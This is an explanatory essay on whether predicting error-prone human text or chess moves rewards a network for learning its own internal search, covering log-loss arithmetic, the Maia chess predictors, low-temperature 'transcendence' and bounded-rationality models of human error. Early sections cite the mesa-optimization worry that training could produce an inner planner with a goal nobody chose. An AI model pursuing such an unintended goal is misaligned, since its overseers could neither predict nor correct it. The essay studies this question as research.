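# Does human error in training data limit the search a text predictor learns?

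## What prediction training rewards when the people predicted make mistakes

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Developers train it on a very large record of text, most of it by human authors, and adjust the network's parameters to give higher probabilities to the tokens that actually came next. This is called next-token prediction, and the resulting model is a predictor. Nobody marks the text as good or bad, so if an author added two numbers wrong, training rewards the network for giving the wrong sum a higher probability. The same method works on any sequence, such as the moves of a chess game. After prediction training, developers usually train a language model in other ways, such as reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs for their results.

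Much of the training data records people pursuing goals, such as winning an argument, debugging a program or choosing a move in a game. These people plan only a few steps ahead and make mistakes. Does learning to predict them push a network to build its own planner, and if so, do their mistakes limit how strong that planner becomes?

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) provides a definition of "planner" under the term "optimizer". An optimizer is a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Behaviour alone doesn't show whether a system is an optimizer. For example, a bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle without doing any search, because its designer has already searched for a shape that works. Gradient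 descent, the usual training procedure, is an optimizer because it searches for parameter settings that do well, but the network it produces may or may not be one. Inner search is a search over actions or plans that a trained network carries out within its own computation.

The boundary of this definition is unclear. Evan Hubinger told Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP (2021) that optimization is notoriously hard to define, and he called his paper's definition very mechanistic. *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, a forum post named after the 2019 paper's term for optimization inside a trained network, treats optimization as a matter of degree. A grandmaster with one second to move is probably not working through a tree of variations, but years of working through such trees shaped the habits that produce the move. On this view, today's networks contain a messy stack of heuristics with search-like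 parts, and a textbook search algorithm is the wrong thing to look for.

Training tends to favour compact solutions, and a search procedure is a compact way to store a complicated policy. A short program that looks ahead can find a sensible move in more chess positions than any table could hold. If people produced the training data by pursuing goals, the most compact good predictor of them may be one that represents those goals and works out what somebody pursuing them would do. Hubinger and colleagues thought that predicting human behaviour might take a process similar to human judgment, including motives, and that a network able to reason about other people's optimizing could reuse that machinery for its own optimizing. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) made a stronger claim. It ruled out "a loose collection of heuristics" as a description of what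 a highly capable language model could be inside, because predicting agents like humans should require some optimization. The worry is that a developer could then unintentionally train a planner with a goal that nobody chose.

The limit claim is that predicting error-prone people rewards no more search than those people carried out. The reasoning is that the people in the record are bounded agents, meaning agents that pursue goals with limited time, memory and computation, so a network that predicts them should need no more planning than they did. A common, cruder version holds that the smartest human authors set a ceiling for the model. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* and Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) both argue against that version. A commenter under Yudkowsky's essay, titotal, used chess to argue for a limit. Even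 if a future model were trained on every game between humans, leaving out computers and cheats, and modelled Magnus Carlsen at his best, titotal argued, it would be learning human chess, and Stockfish, a leading chess program, would crush it.

### What the loss rewards

Training lowers a predictor's average log loss. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what happened, and it is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. The loss is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 nats for one half, and 4.61 nats for one in a hundred.

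Write P for the probabilities with which people choose among the actions open to them in some situation, and Q for the predictor's probabilities. The expected loss is the sum of −P(a) log Q(a) over all actions a. Adding and subtracting P(a) log P(a) inside the sum splits it in two:

$$L(Q) = \underbrace{-\sum_a P(a)\log P(a)}_{\text{entropy of the human choices}} + \underbrace{\sum_a P(a)\log\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}}_{\text{divergence of the model from them}}$$

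The entropy measures how unpredictable the people are, and changing the model does not alter it. *Neural Scaling Laws for Jet Generation* (2026), which applies next-token prediction to particle physics, calls it the irreducible loss. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is never negative and is zero only when the model's distribution Q equals the human distribution P. *Unraveling Syntax* (Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio, 2025) states that a language model's loss is the sum of these two terms and concludes that whatever minimizes the loss also minimizes the divergence. The best possible predictor therefore reproduces the human distribution, including each blunder as often as people make it.

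In a hypothetical chess position, players of a certain strength find the best move 30% of the time, make a particular blunder 60% of the time and play a third move the remaining 10%. Four predictors would fare as follows.

| Predictor | Best move | Blunder | Third move | Average loss (nats) | Excess over entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly certain of the best move | 98% | 1% | 1% | 3.23 | 2.33 |
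| Nearly certain of the blunder | 1% | 98% | 1% | 1.85 | 0.96 |
| Equal odds on all three | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 1.10 | 0.20 |
| Same odds as the players | 30% | 60% | 10% | 0.90 | 0 |

The predictor that is nearly certain of the best move would play chess well, but it has the highest loss. Its loss is more than two nats above that of a predictor that gives all three moves equal probability. Putting nearly all the probability on the most common move also does badly, because the players choose a different move 40% of the time. Only a predictor that matches how often the players choose each move gets the loss down to 0.90 nats, the entropy of their choices.

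But that floor depends on what information the predictor has. Suppose half of these games come from players short of time, who choose the three moves 10%, 80% and 10% of the time, and half come from players with plenty of time, who choose them 50%, 40% and 10% of the time. The overall split is still 30/60/10, but a predictor with access to the clock can match each group separately, which lowers its average loss to about 0.79. This improvement comes from using evidence about the players and doesn't require a better understanding of the position.

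A trained network will not reach the floor. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020) notes that limits of optimization, data and expressive power keep models from the ideal solution, which therefore shows only the best that language modeling could achieve. *Foundation-Preserving Optimization in Generalized Eigenspace* (2026) splits the remaining divergence into a part due to imperfect training and a part that no model of the given class could remove. The identity specifies what a predictor should output, but not how a network of limited size gets close to that output, whether by inner search or by some other route.

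### Outputs, computation and search

People who argue about whether human error limits a text predictor often mean different limits. They may mean a limit on how good the model's outputs are, how much computation training rewards, or how strong a search over plans training rewards.

The chess example from titotal is about a predictor's outputs, and arithmetic is nearly enough to work out how good those will be. If a predictor models weak players perfectly and its moves are sampled at the probabilities it assigns, it plays exactly as well as they do. Any stronger play has to come from stronger players in the training data or from using the predictor for something other than plain sampling.

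There is no such cap on computation. Matching the probabilities of what people will write may take a great deal of calculation. Yudkowsky wrote that a predictor need not be only as intelligent as whatever generated the text, partly because foreseeing an error can be harder than making one. Models already show some of this extra ability. In the forum dialogue *Goal oriented cognition in "a single forward pass"*, habryka expected a model of human text to develop many vastly superhuman capabilities, and gave as examples the number of facts it had memorized and next-token prediction itself, neither of which is planning.

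Training may not produce an ability even if the loss would in principle reward it. Paul Christiano, replying to Yudkowsky, imagined a game of rock-paper-scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption. If training produces a player that wins a third of its games, we can't infer anything about what that player has learned from the difficulty of perfect play. Jan Kulveit made a related objection in the same thread. Predictors have limited resources, so what the loss would reward in an unlimited mind is weak evidence of what a limited one will compute. This seems right, and it means we can't conclude that a model will be more than human because its task is harder than being human, or that the process inside it is weak because the record contains errors.

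A network that predicts weak moves can still encode enough chess knowledge for much stronger play. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender et al., 2026) studied Maia-2, one of a family of networks that predict human chess moves at a given rating. It used positions where the network predicts a blunder at a low stated rating and the best move at a high one. Simple classifiers identified 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, from the network's internal state with about 96% accuracy, which barely changed with the stated rating. Retraining only the final layer raised the share of best moves in the lowest rating band from 14.4% to 82.8%. But the same weights were also trained to predict players rated 2000 and above, whose games may have supplied the knowledge. The experiment doesn't show how much of that knowledge training on weak players alone would have produced.

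Not all computation is search, which involves comparing plans. The network that reads the clock in the example above computes more than one that ignores it, but it compares no plans. Next-token prediction can still reward looking ahead, even though the score depends only on the token being predicted. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* gives the example of a chess move, where efficiently working out the best move probably involves reasoning about the opponent's replies several moves on.

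How much looking ahead would training put into a network? Hubinger and colleagues offered a toy model. A task comes in N different situations, each of which needs its own policy, and training has P bits of selection to spend, where one bit halves the set of candidates. Training could spend everything on tuning habits, or it could spend f(x) bits on finding a network that does x bits of searching for itself whenever a situation comes up. Tuning has to cover all N situations, while the network's own search goes wholly into the one at hand. The amount of selection behind each action is then

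$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

and the model assumes that training picks the x that makes this largest. If search gets steadily more expensive to build, the maximum lies where f′(x) = N, that is, where one more bit of inner search would cost N bits of training. The more varied the situations, the more search. Its authors say that the model rests on many questionable simplifications.

That formula does not include the skill of the people in the record, because the model assumes that more selection means a better score. The claim that human error limits search amounts to denying this assumption for predictors of error-prone people. When players blunder 60% of the time, searching harder for the best move must at some point stop improving the prediction. The two sides disagree about whether that point lies at the depth the players reached or past it, which the formula for log loss does not determine.

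A predictor might also search over something other than a player's possible moves, such as which parts of the world to model closely. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger and colleagues argue that a competent predictor has to make this choice, and that it probably needs some planning machinery to manage its own attention. The fact that humans plan shallowly would not obviously limit that planning. Since the arithmetic mostly concerns outputs, evidence from actual models matters mainly for the claims about computation and search.

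### Why chess is the usual test

In ordinary text, it is hard to tell how skilled an author was or which sentences were mistakes. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) describes what a better subject for studying error would need: a very large number of recorded decisions and their circumstances, a task that is difficult even for experts, and an algorithm that can tell right choices from wrong ones. Chess meets all three requirements, and the paper uses about 200 million amateur games from one internet server and about a million tournament games by the world's strongest players.

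Chess also comes with a measure of skill. An Elo rating is a number for playing strength, computed from results against rated opponents. If one player's rating exceeds another's by D points, the stronger player's expected score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as one half, is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

A player rated 200 points above an opponent has an expected score of about 0.76, and one rated 400 points above has an expected score of about 0.91. Most amateurs in Anderson and colleagues' data are rated between 1000 and 2000, and fewer than about five people at any time are rated above 2800. Scales differ somewhat between populations of players, and *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough range of 500 to 3000. Ratings let a researcher hold a position fixed, vary only the player's strength, and compare the predictions.

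Chess programs, called engines, grade the moves. They are far stronger than any human and can score every legal move, though their scores are estimates, and two moves with different scores may lead to the same result. For positions with only a few pieces left, a tablebase is better because it lists the outcome under perfect play. Anderson and colleagues used one covering positions with up to six pieces, and counted a move as a blunder if it turned a forced win into a draw or a loss, or a forced draw into a loss. By that definition, the difficulty of the position predicted blunders considerably better than the player's rating or the time left on the clock. Jiao and colleagues, who work with full boards, use an engine's estimate instead, and call a move a blunder if it lowers the probability of winning by more than ten percentage points compared with the best move. An engine can also be a benchmark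 for bounded play. *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (2020) compares people, move by move, with an engine of about their own strength.

Chess simplifies one part of the problem because nearly all the players in the game records are trying to win, so a network trained on those records has little to learn about their goals. The difficulty in predicting their moves lies almost entirely in how far each player looked ahead and where they went wrong.

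## Chess models that predict human moves at a given rating

Researchers at the University of Toronto and their collaborators developed the Maia networks, including Maia-2, and introduced the first in 2020. The usual score for a network that predicts human moves is move-matching accuracy, how often its most probable move is the one the human played.

### The first Maia networks

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) adapted AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. The network gives each move a probability and estimates who is winning, and the search uses both to decide which later positions to explore. The first Maia networks kept this kind of network but left out the search. These search-free models pick a move in one pass through the network.

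The training games came from Lichess, a free online chess server. The researchers sorted them into bands of 100 rating points and trained nine networks, one for each band from 1100 to 1900, on 12 million games each. Each network received the current position and the last six moves by each player. For testing, they drew 10,000 games per band from a later month. They dropped the first ten half-moves of each game, which players often know by heart, and moves made with under 30 seconds on the player's clock. About 500,000 positions per band remained.

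The Maia paper compared its networks with two chess engines on the same positions. Fifteen versions of Stockfish, each with a different limit on search depth, matched between 33% and 41% of human moves. Versions of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source recreation of AlphaZero, matched at most 46%. Maia's accuracy ranged from 46%, when the network for 1900-rated players predicted the moves of 1100-rated players, to 52.9%. Later models are more accurate, but the comparison with engines is still informative.

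Chess sites often weaken an engine by capping its search depth, but this is a poor imitation of a person who looks only a few moves ahead. Every capped version of Stockfish matched strong players better than weak ones, so a low cap did not make the engine resemble a weak player. Even for fairly weak players, the strongest version of Stockfish predicted moves better than the other versions, although it plays far better than they do.

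Stockfish's best accuracy at predicting human moves in any rating band was 39.1% at depth 1 and 41.1% at depth 15. This counts a little against the claim that human error limits the search a predictor learns. Weak players often choose good moves, so identifying good moves helps predict theirs, and a deeper search identifies them more reliably. But the gain from deeper search was small, while training on human games raised accuracy by more than ten further points.

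Letting a Maia network explore ten lines of play before choosing a move lowered its accuracy at predicting human moves by five to ten percentage points, and exploring more lines made no further difference. This is probably because tree search shifts the choice towards moves that win, and people often play something else. Giving the network the preceding moves raised its accuracy by about three percentage points.

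Each Maia network was most accurate on players near its own training band, usually one band higher. The network for 1100 peaked at 50.8% on 1200-rated players, and the one for 1900 peaked on 1900-rated players. Maia Chess' *Introducing Maia* (2020) explains why this was a surprise. If human play were a mixture of good moves and random blunders, with weaker players blundering more often, the good move would usually be the best guess at every rating. All nine networks would then have learned to pick it, and all would have been most accurate on the strongest players.

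The separate peaks show that players of similar strength tend to make the same mistakes. In one of the team's examples, White can push a pawn to attack the opponent's queen, a tempting move that gives away most of White's advantage. The networks for 1100 to 1400 predicted the push, and the networks for 1500 and above predicted the correct capture. But even the networks for 1100 and 1900 agreed on the most probable move in 65% of positions.

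### Predicting blunders

All the models predicted good moves more accurately than bad ones. But when a player made a terrible blunder, such as leaving a queen to be captured, Maia predicted the exact move about 25% of the time, according to Maia Chess. That is far above chance, since a typical position has about 30 legal moves.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also trained a separate network to predict whether a player's next move would be a blunder, without predicting the specific move. They identified blunders using Stockfish's evaluations and the ten-point threshold described earlier. The training set held 182 million blunders and 272 million other moves. The test set had equal numbers of each, so guessing would score 50%.

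| Method | Board only | Board plus ratings, clocks and engine score |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest (a standard statistical method) | 56.4% | 63.0% |
| Simple neural network | 62.9% | 66.0% |
| Network modelled on AlphaZero's | 67.7% | 71.7% |

The researchers' best network predicted with 76.9% accuracy whether more than a tenth of the players who reached a position had blundered, for positions that had come up more than ten times. Pooling many players probably helped by averaging out individual noise.

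These results show that a chess position contains a good deal of information about when people will make mistakes. They are weaker evidence about what prediction training produces, because the network learned from human moves that Stockfish had labeled. The best of the individual scores was also achieved with Stockfish's evaluation as an input. The specialized network did far better at this task than the ordinary move-predicting networks.

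### Ratings as an input

The nine networks from 2020 were separate, so they couldn't learn from one another's games, and their predictions sometimes changed erratically from one rating to the next. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced them with a single network that takes both players' ratings as inputs. It trained on 169 million games and used only the current position, not the moves before it. Its accuracy, averaged over three broad skill groups, was 53.25%, compared with 51.39% for the best of the 2020 networks.

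The larger improvement was in consistency. In 27% of positions, Maia-2 assigned the correct move a higher probability at every step up in the stated rating, compared with about 1% for the older networks. Changing the player's rating changed the predicted move up to 22% of the time, while changing the opponent's rating changed it at most 6% of the time.

Maia-3, from Monroe and colleagues, is the most accurate of the series. It is a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, but its tokens are the 64 squares of the board. Each token encodes which piece stood on that square in the current position and the seven before it. An added component adjusts how strongly the squares influence one another, so the network can account for how pieces move. The network outputs a probability for every pair of starting and destination squares, and also predicts the game's result.

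The network also receives both players' ratings. Training learns one vector for a rating of 0 and another for a rating of 5000, and the network represents a rating k as a blend of the two:

$$e_k = \frac{5000-k}{5000}\,e_{\text{weak}} + \frac{k}{5000}\,e_{\text{strong}}$$

The network therefore represents a 1500-rated player as 70% of the weak vector plus 30% of the strong one. This blend only specifies which rating to predict, and the network still has to learn from the games how players at each rating behave.

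Most Lichess players are of middling strength, so training on a plain sample of games would mainly teach the network to predict their moves. The researchers therefore divided the games into 22 rating bands, from below 600 to above 2600, and resampled them so that each band counted about equally. This matters for the claim that human error limits the search a predictor learns, because Maia-3 learned from many strong players as well as weak ones and must use the same weights to predict both.

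The largest Maia-3 network, which has 79 million parameters, matched the human move in 57.1% of 884,049 positions from fast Lichess games. The paper's comparison also includes Allie, a network that reads a game as a sequence of moves.

| Model | Accuracy | Parameters | Uses earlier moves | Program searches ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia-3, large | 57.1% | 79 million | Yes | No |
| Maia-3, medium | 56.6% | 23 million | Yes | No |
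| Allie with search | 55.9% | 355 million | Yes | Yes |
| Allie without search | 55.7% | 355 million | Yes | No |
| Maia-3, small | 55.4% | 5 million | Yes | No |
| GPT-3.5 | 53.7% | 175 billion | Yes | No |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% | 23 million | No | No |
| 2020 Maia network nearest the player's rating | 51.6% | 92 million for all nine | Yes | No |

*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024), the paper that introduced Allie, reports the score for GPT-3.5, an older general-purpose language model from OpenAI. GPT-3.5 predicted human moves better than both Maia-2 and the 2020 networks, which researchers built specifically for this task. So training on text can produce a good predictor of human chess moves, although GPT-3.5 needed vastly more parameters.

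The comparison isn't quite even, because Maia-2 trained on slower games than the ones in this test and had no access to earlier moves. Earlier moves help a fair amount. The smallest Maia-3 model scored 54.0% with only the current position and 55.4% with seven earlier ones. Increasing that to 31 earlier positions added nothing.

This history gives the network evidence about the player, and may reveal a plan or a weakness. It helped most with low-rated players. A perfect player would hardly need it, since the current position contains almost everything that matters for choosing the best move. As with the clock in the earlier example, the extra information about the player improves the network's predictions without requiring it to search further ahead.

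### How the training target affects strength

Monroe and colleagues trained the same architecture on games that Leela played against itself, exploring 600 positions before each move. The network, Leela-CF, learned to predict what share of that search went to each possible move. It reached a rating of 2374 and solved 93.5% of a set of chess puzzles by playing its most probable move after a single pass. The full Leela engine, using networks of this design with tree search, won three online tournaments that included Stockfish.

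The rating of 2374 comes from a tournament among chess programs and isn't comparable with Lichess ratings. The paper gives no playing strength for Maia-3, and Leela-CF is more than twice Maia-3's size, so the gap between them can't be measured exactly. But training rewarded Leela-CF for matching a strong engine's choices and Maia-3 for matching amateurs' moves, including their mistakes.

In a similar comparison from 2020, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg report that Leela, with the help of its search program, can go from random moves to superhuman play after 12 million self-play games. The same number of games between 1100-rated humans produced a Maia network that plays like an amateur. The training target evidently affects how well these networks play much more than the architecture does. Leela-CF also shows that one pass through a network can be enough to choose strong moves, so the lack of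 a search program cannot fully explain Maia's human level of play.

### Why the most probable move can beat the typical player

Maia's bots play their most probable move instead of sampling from their predicted probabilities. This can make them better than the players they learned from. Suppose two players each find the right move in some position 40% of the time. The other 60% of the time, the first player makes mistake A and the second makes mistake B. A network trained on both gives 40% to the right move and 30% to each mistake, so its most probable move is the right one.

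Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, studied this effect. They started by proving that plain sampling can't produce it. Suppose k players contribute equally to the data in every position. The best possible predictor then reproduces the average of their move probabilities. If R(f) is the expected reward from playing according to f, and f₁ to f_k are the players, then

$$R\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i\right) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \leq \max_i R(f_i)$$

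A predictor that samples its moves performs at the average of the players it learned from, so it can't do better than the best of them. The proof assumes that each player contributes equally to the training data. The authors note that sampling might beat every player if the better players supplied more of the data in the positions they handled well.

Sampling at a lower temperature favors the most probable move. The usual method raises each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and temperatures near 0 put almost all the probability on the most probable move. In the example with two players, lowering the temperature to 0.1 raises the probability of the right move from 40% to about 90%. The paper proves that sampling at a low enough temperature beats the best player if and only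 if always choosing the most probable move does.

To test this, the researchers trained three networks with 50 million parameters each on Lichess games written out as text, without giving them the rules or a picture of the board. The networks trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500, respectively. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two played at a rating of about 1500, well above anyone in their training data. The third did not exceed its limit of 1500.

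For the network limited to players rated 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the average estimated probability of winning by only 2.15 percentage points per move. Most of the gain came from a small number of positions. That fits the idea that amateurs play reasonably for long stretches and then lose games through occasional blunders, which they don't all make in the same positions.

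The effect depends on people making different mistakes. Zhang and colleagues looked at positions that occurred more than 100 times and found that players' choices varied less in the data that went up to 1500. They suggest that this is why the third network failed to improve on its players. That seems plausible, but the networks were also small and were not given the board position, so 1500 may have been about as well as they could play.

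If most players make the same mistake, a bot that always plays the most probable move makes it more often than they do. In the earlier example, 60% of players make the same blunder and 30% find the best move, so the bot blunders every time. The 2020 networks for ratings 1100 to 1400 did the same when they chose the tempting pawn push.

Maia's developers, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues, wrote in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* that every Maia plays above its training level. They compared the bot trained at the 1100 level to a committee of 1100-rated players whose individual mistakes tend to average out. The bots' Lichess profiles show play above the training level for two of the three.

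| Bot | Target rating | Ratings shown on its Lichess profile |
|---|---|---|
| maia1 | 1100 | 1469 in blitz, 1605 in classical |
| maia5 | 1500 | 1657 in bullet, 1662 in rapid |
| maia9 | 1900 | 1611 in blitz |

In blitz, a fast format, maia1's Lichess rating was 369 points above its target of 1100, which would give it an expected score of about 0.89 against an 1100-rated player. The bot for 1500 was about 160 points above its target on Lichess, but maia9, the bot for 1900, was 289 points below its target, contrary to the team's general statement. Maia9's blitz rating was only 142 points higher than maia1's, although their targets are 800 points apart.

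Each of these ratings was taken at a single time, and ratings drift. Lichess keeps a separate rating for each format, and people who play against bots may choose their opponents differently or learn to exploit a bot's habits. Even so, the pattern resembles the one in *Transcendence*: the gains are large for models of weak players and shrink as the players get stronger. A natural explanation for maia9's result is that 1900-rated players win partly through calculation that the network doesn't reproduce, and averaging out their errors can't make up for the missing calculation.

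The two sets of results are connected because Zhang and colleagues rated their networks by playing them against Stockfish, whose Lichess rating they had first estimated from games against the Maia bots. Any error in the bots' ratings would therefore carry over to the networks' ratings, but it would have to be very large to erase a gain of around 500 points for the network limited to players rated 1000.

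The network doesn't need to search to gain this extra strength. The gain comes from how someone uses its probabilities after training, and the same network sampled at temperature 1 would play no better than its sources. Zhang and colleagues caution that removing errors this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert couldn't.

### What the accuracy figures can settle

The Maia results support part of the claim that human error limits the search a predictor learns. A network can predict the moves of weak and average players about as well as any method so far, even with no program searching through later positions. Prediction training also penalizes the best move wherever people tend to play a different one.

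Monroe and colleagues found that making the network larger improved predictions of strong players several times more than predictions of weak ones, for whom accuracy seemed to level off at around 50%. They explain this by arguing that weak play is simple but inconsistent, which leaves little for a better model to learn, while strong play is more consistent but takes more sophistication to predict. The result is some further evidence that predicting weak players does not reward ever deeper calculation, since larger networks should otherwise have kept getting better at it.

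All the Maia-3 networks had eight layers. The larger ones were wider, so they could do more calculation in each layer, but not more steps in sequence. Looking further ahead probably requires more steps, because the value of a move depends on the reply to it, and then on the reply to that. An experiment with deeper networks would better test whether predicting weak players rewards more search.

It's also unclear how much of human play is unpredictable. Maia-3 fails to predict 43% of moves, and even a perfect predictor would miss many of them. In the example position, where players choose the three moves 30%, 60% and 10% of the time, a predictor without further information can be right at most 60% of the time. With access to the clock, the best possible accuracy rises to 65%.

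Most positions in the middle of a game occur only once, so researchers can't measure this ceiling by comparing many people's choices in the same position. They have to estimate it from how well their models do, which makes it easy to mistake a weak model for an unpredictable player. *Predicting Human Chess Moves* (2025) used models that predict a move from the sequence of moves just before it. It attributed their low accuracy in the middle of the game mainly to inconsistent players in two of its skill groups. But exact sequences rarely repeat by that stage, so these models would struggle even with consistent players.

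Some of what looks random from a player's rating is predictable from other information. Including seven earlier positions improved Maia-3's predictions, especially for weaker players. When the team continued training one of the 2020 networks on a single person's games, its accuracy for that person rose as high as 65%, according to Maia Chess. The errors of a model given only the rating are therefore a poor measure of human randomness. These gains could come from learning someone's habits and favourite openings, so they don't show that deeper search would help.

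Move-matching accuracy also leaves out much of what the training loss measures. In the earlier table of four predictors, the one that gives the blunder a probability near 1 and the one whose probabilities match the players' move frequencies both have an accuracy of 60%, but their losses are 1.85 and 0.90 nats. A network might become much better at estimating how likely a player is to see the best move and hardly improve its accuracy. For the strongest of Tang and colleagues' three skill groups, Maia-2 was less than one percentage point more accurate than the 2020 network for the 1900 rating. Yet on another test set, its perplexity (the exponential of the average log loss) was 4.02, compared with 4.86 for the older network, a difference of about 0.19 nats per move.

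Accuracy also doesn't show how a network arrives at its predictions. One network might recognize the kind of position in which 1100-rated players push the wrong pawn. Another might find the best move by looking several moves ahead, then estimate how likely an 1100-rated player is to miss it. Both could give the same probabilities in every test position, even though only the second searches internally.

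## Two models of human error: noisy choice and search that stops early

How much search it takes to predict a mistake depends on what caused it. Suppose a chess player makes a natural-looking move and loses a queen two moves later. The player may have had a fair idea of what each move was worth and chosen badly anyway, through carelessness or chance, or may have stopped calculating before reaching the loss. Predicting the first kind of mistake requires a network to work out what the moves are really worth, which can take more calculation than the player did. For the second kind, the network only has to search as far as the player did.

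### Noise added to the right answer

The usual description of careless choice is the Boltzmann model, in which an action's probability rises exponentially with its true value. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, credit it to work by R. Duncan Luce from 1959. An agent in situation s takes action a with probability

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta R(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta R(s,b)}}$$

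Here R(s, a) is the true value of the action, and the sum runs over every available action. β controls how closely the agent's choices follow the values. At β = 0 the agent picks every action equally often, and as β grows it picks the best one almost every time. At intermediate values of β, the agent often makes mistakes that lose little value but rarely makes ones that lose a lot. Researchers have applied the same formula to whole routes, stated preferences and corrections.

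Because a move's probability always rises with its true value, the model can't describe a mistake that most people make. In the earlier example, 60% of players blunder and 30% find the best move, but any positive β makes the best move more likely than the blunder. The model also can't account for the tempting pawn push that the Maia networks for 1100 to 1400 predicted.

Jacob and colleagues object that the formula accounts for an action's value but not for how hard that value is to work out. In their example, an agent prefers an orange star to a blue one in a maze where both are easy to find. In a maze where finding the orange star takes a harder search, the agent settles for the blue one, even though the best route to the orange star hasn't become any longer. A Boltzmann agent would behave the same way in both mazes because the true values haven't changed, while an agent that looks only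 a limited number of steps ahead would switch to the blue star.

### Search with a hidden budget

Their alternative is the latent inference budget model. An inference budget is the amount of search an agent does before it acts, and it is latent because nobody observes it directly. The agent draws a budget, searches that much, and acts on whatever values it has found by then. Somebody who sees only the actions has to add up the possibilities:

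$$P(a \mid s) = \sum_k p(k)\, P_k(a \mid s)$$

In this sum, p(k) is the probability that the agent searches for k steps, and P_k gives its choice probabilities after k steps. Fitting the model means finding the p(k), and the agent's goals if they are unknown, that make the recorded actions most probable. Each group of people, such as chess players in one rating band, gets its own p(k).

An earlier model in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) also drew search budgets at random, from a distribution that favours medium lengths. Its agents carry out a partial plan towards the most promising place they have found, then plan again from there. Jacob and colleagues showed that a modeller can infer budgets with little computation for a wide range of search methods.

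Anytime algorithms avoid running a separate search for every possible budget in the sum. Separate searches of 1 step, 2 steps and so on up to 100 would take 5,050 steps in all. A user can stop an anytime algorithm at any point and still get a usable answer. Formally, it produces a series of states f₁, f₂, …, f_t. Each state is enough to choose an action and takes a constant amount of time to compute from the one before.

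A 100-step search of this kind passes through every state in which a shorter search would have ended, so the modeller can run it once and record the choice probabilities after each step. Evaluating all 100 budgets takes the same 100 search steps as evaluating the largest, plus a little work to record the answers. Monte Carlo tree search works this way because its tree after 100 expansions is the tree after 99 with one more expansion added. So does breadth-first search, which explores everything one step away, then everything two steps away.

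### A pawn now, a queen later

The two models make different predictions in a simple chess position. Move X wins a pawn at once but loses the queen two moves later, so it looks worth +1 pawn at shallow depth, but its true value is −8. The alternative, a quiet move Y, is worth 0 at any depth. Suppose that 60% of players stop at the shallow depth and 40% see the loss, and that each player chooses a move with probability proportional to the exponential of the value they see.

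A player who stops early chooses X with probability e¹/(e¹ + e⁰), which is about 73%. A player who sees the loss chooses it about 0.03% of the time. Across the whole group,

$$0.6 \times 0.731 + 0.4 \times 0.0003 \approx 0.44$$

so players choose X about 44% of the time. A Boltzmann model has only the true values to work with, and it gives X a probability of 1/(1 + e^{8β}). That equals 44% when β is about 0.03, which describes somebody who barely cares about losing a queen.

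Suppose the same players face another position, where they can either win a queen at once, for a net gain of 8, or make a quiet move worth 0. Everyone sees the gain, so nearly everyone takes it. A Boltzmann model with β at 0.03 predicts that only about 56% will. Fitting β to both positions together improves the predictions somewhat, but they are still poor.

| | X chosen | Queen taken | Average log loss (nats) |
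|---|---|---|---|
| The players | 44% | 99.97% | – |
| Boltzmann model, β fitted to the first position | 44% | 56% | 0.63 |
| Boltzmann model, β fitted to both positions | 22% | 78% | 0.53 |
| Early-stopping model | 44% | 99.97% | 0.34 |

In each position, one move is 8 pawns better than the other, so a Boltzmann model with a single β has to predict the same error rate in both. The players make far more errors in the first position because finding the better move there requires more lookahead.

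Some versions of the Boltzmann model let β change from one position to the next. That would fix this example, but the model would have to learn separately which positions are hard. Varying β wouldn't help if every player stopped at the shallow depth. They would then choose X, the worse move, 73% of the time, and a Boltzmann model never gives the worse of two moves more than half the probability unless β is negative.

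Both models use an exponential choice rule. In the noisy-choice model, the exponent contains the true values, while in the early-stopping model it contains the values the player had found when the search stopped.

### Mazes, colours and chess

Jacob and colleagues tested their model on three tasks. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions on each. The comparison model in the fourth column is a Boltzmann model for the mazes and the colour game, and a different kind of model for chess.

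| Task | No search | Fixed amount of search | Comparison model | Inferred budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 5 | 16 | 20 | 44 |
| Colour game, grouped by player skill | 83.3 | 83.0 | 83.9 | 84.0 |
| Colour game, grouped by difficulty | 83.3 | 83.0 | 83.5 | 82.7 |
| Chess, grouped by player rating | 42.06 | 43.64 | 43.77 | 44.17 |

The largest gain came from the mazes, each of which had five exits with different rewards. Five simulated agents searched 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead, estimated the value of the places they could reach, and chose a direction based on those estimates. The model recovered their search budgets almost perfectly, while fitting the Boltzmann model showed no significant difference between the agent that looked 1 step ahead and the one that looked 20.

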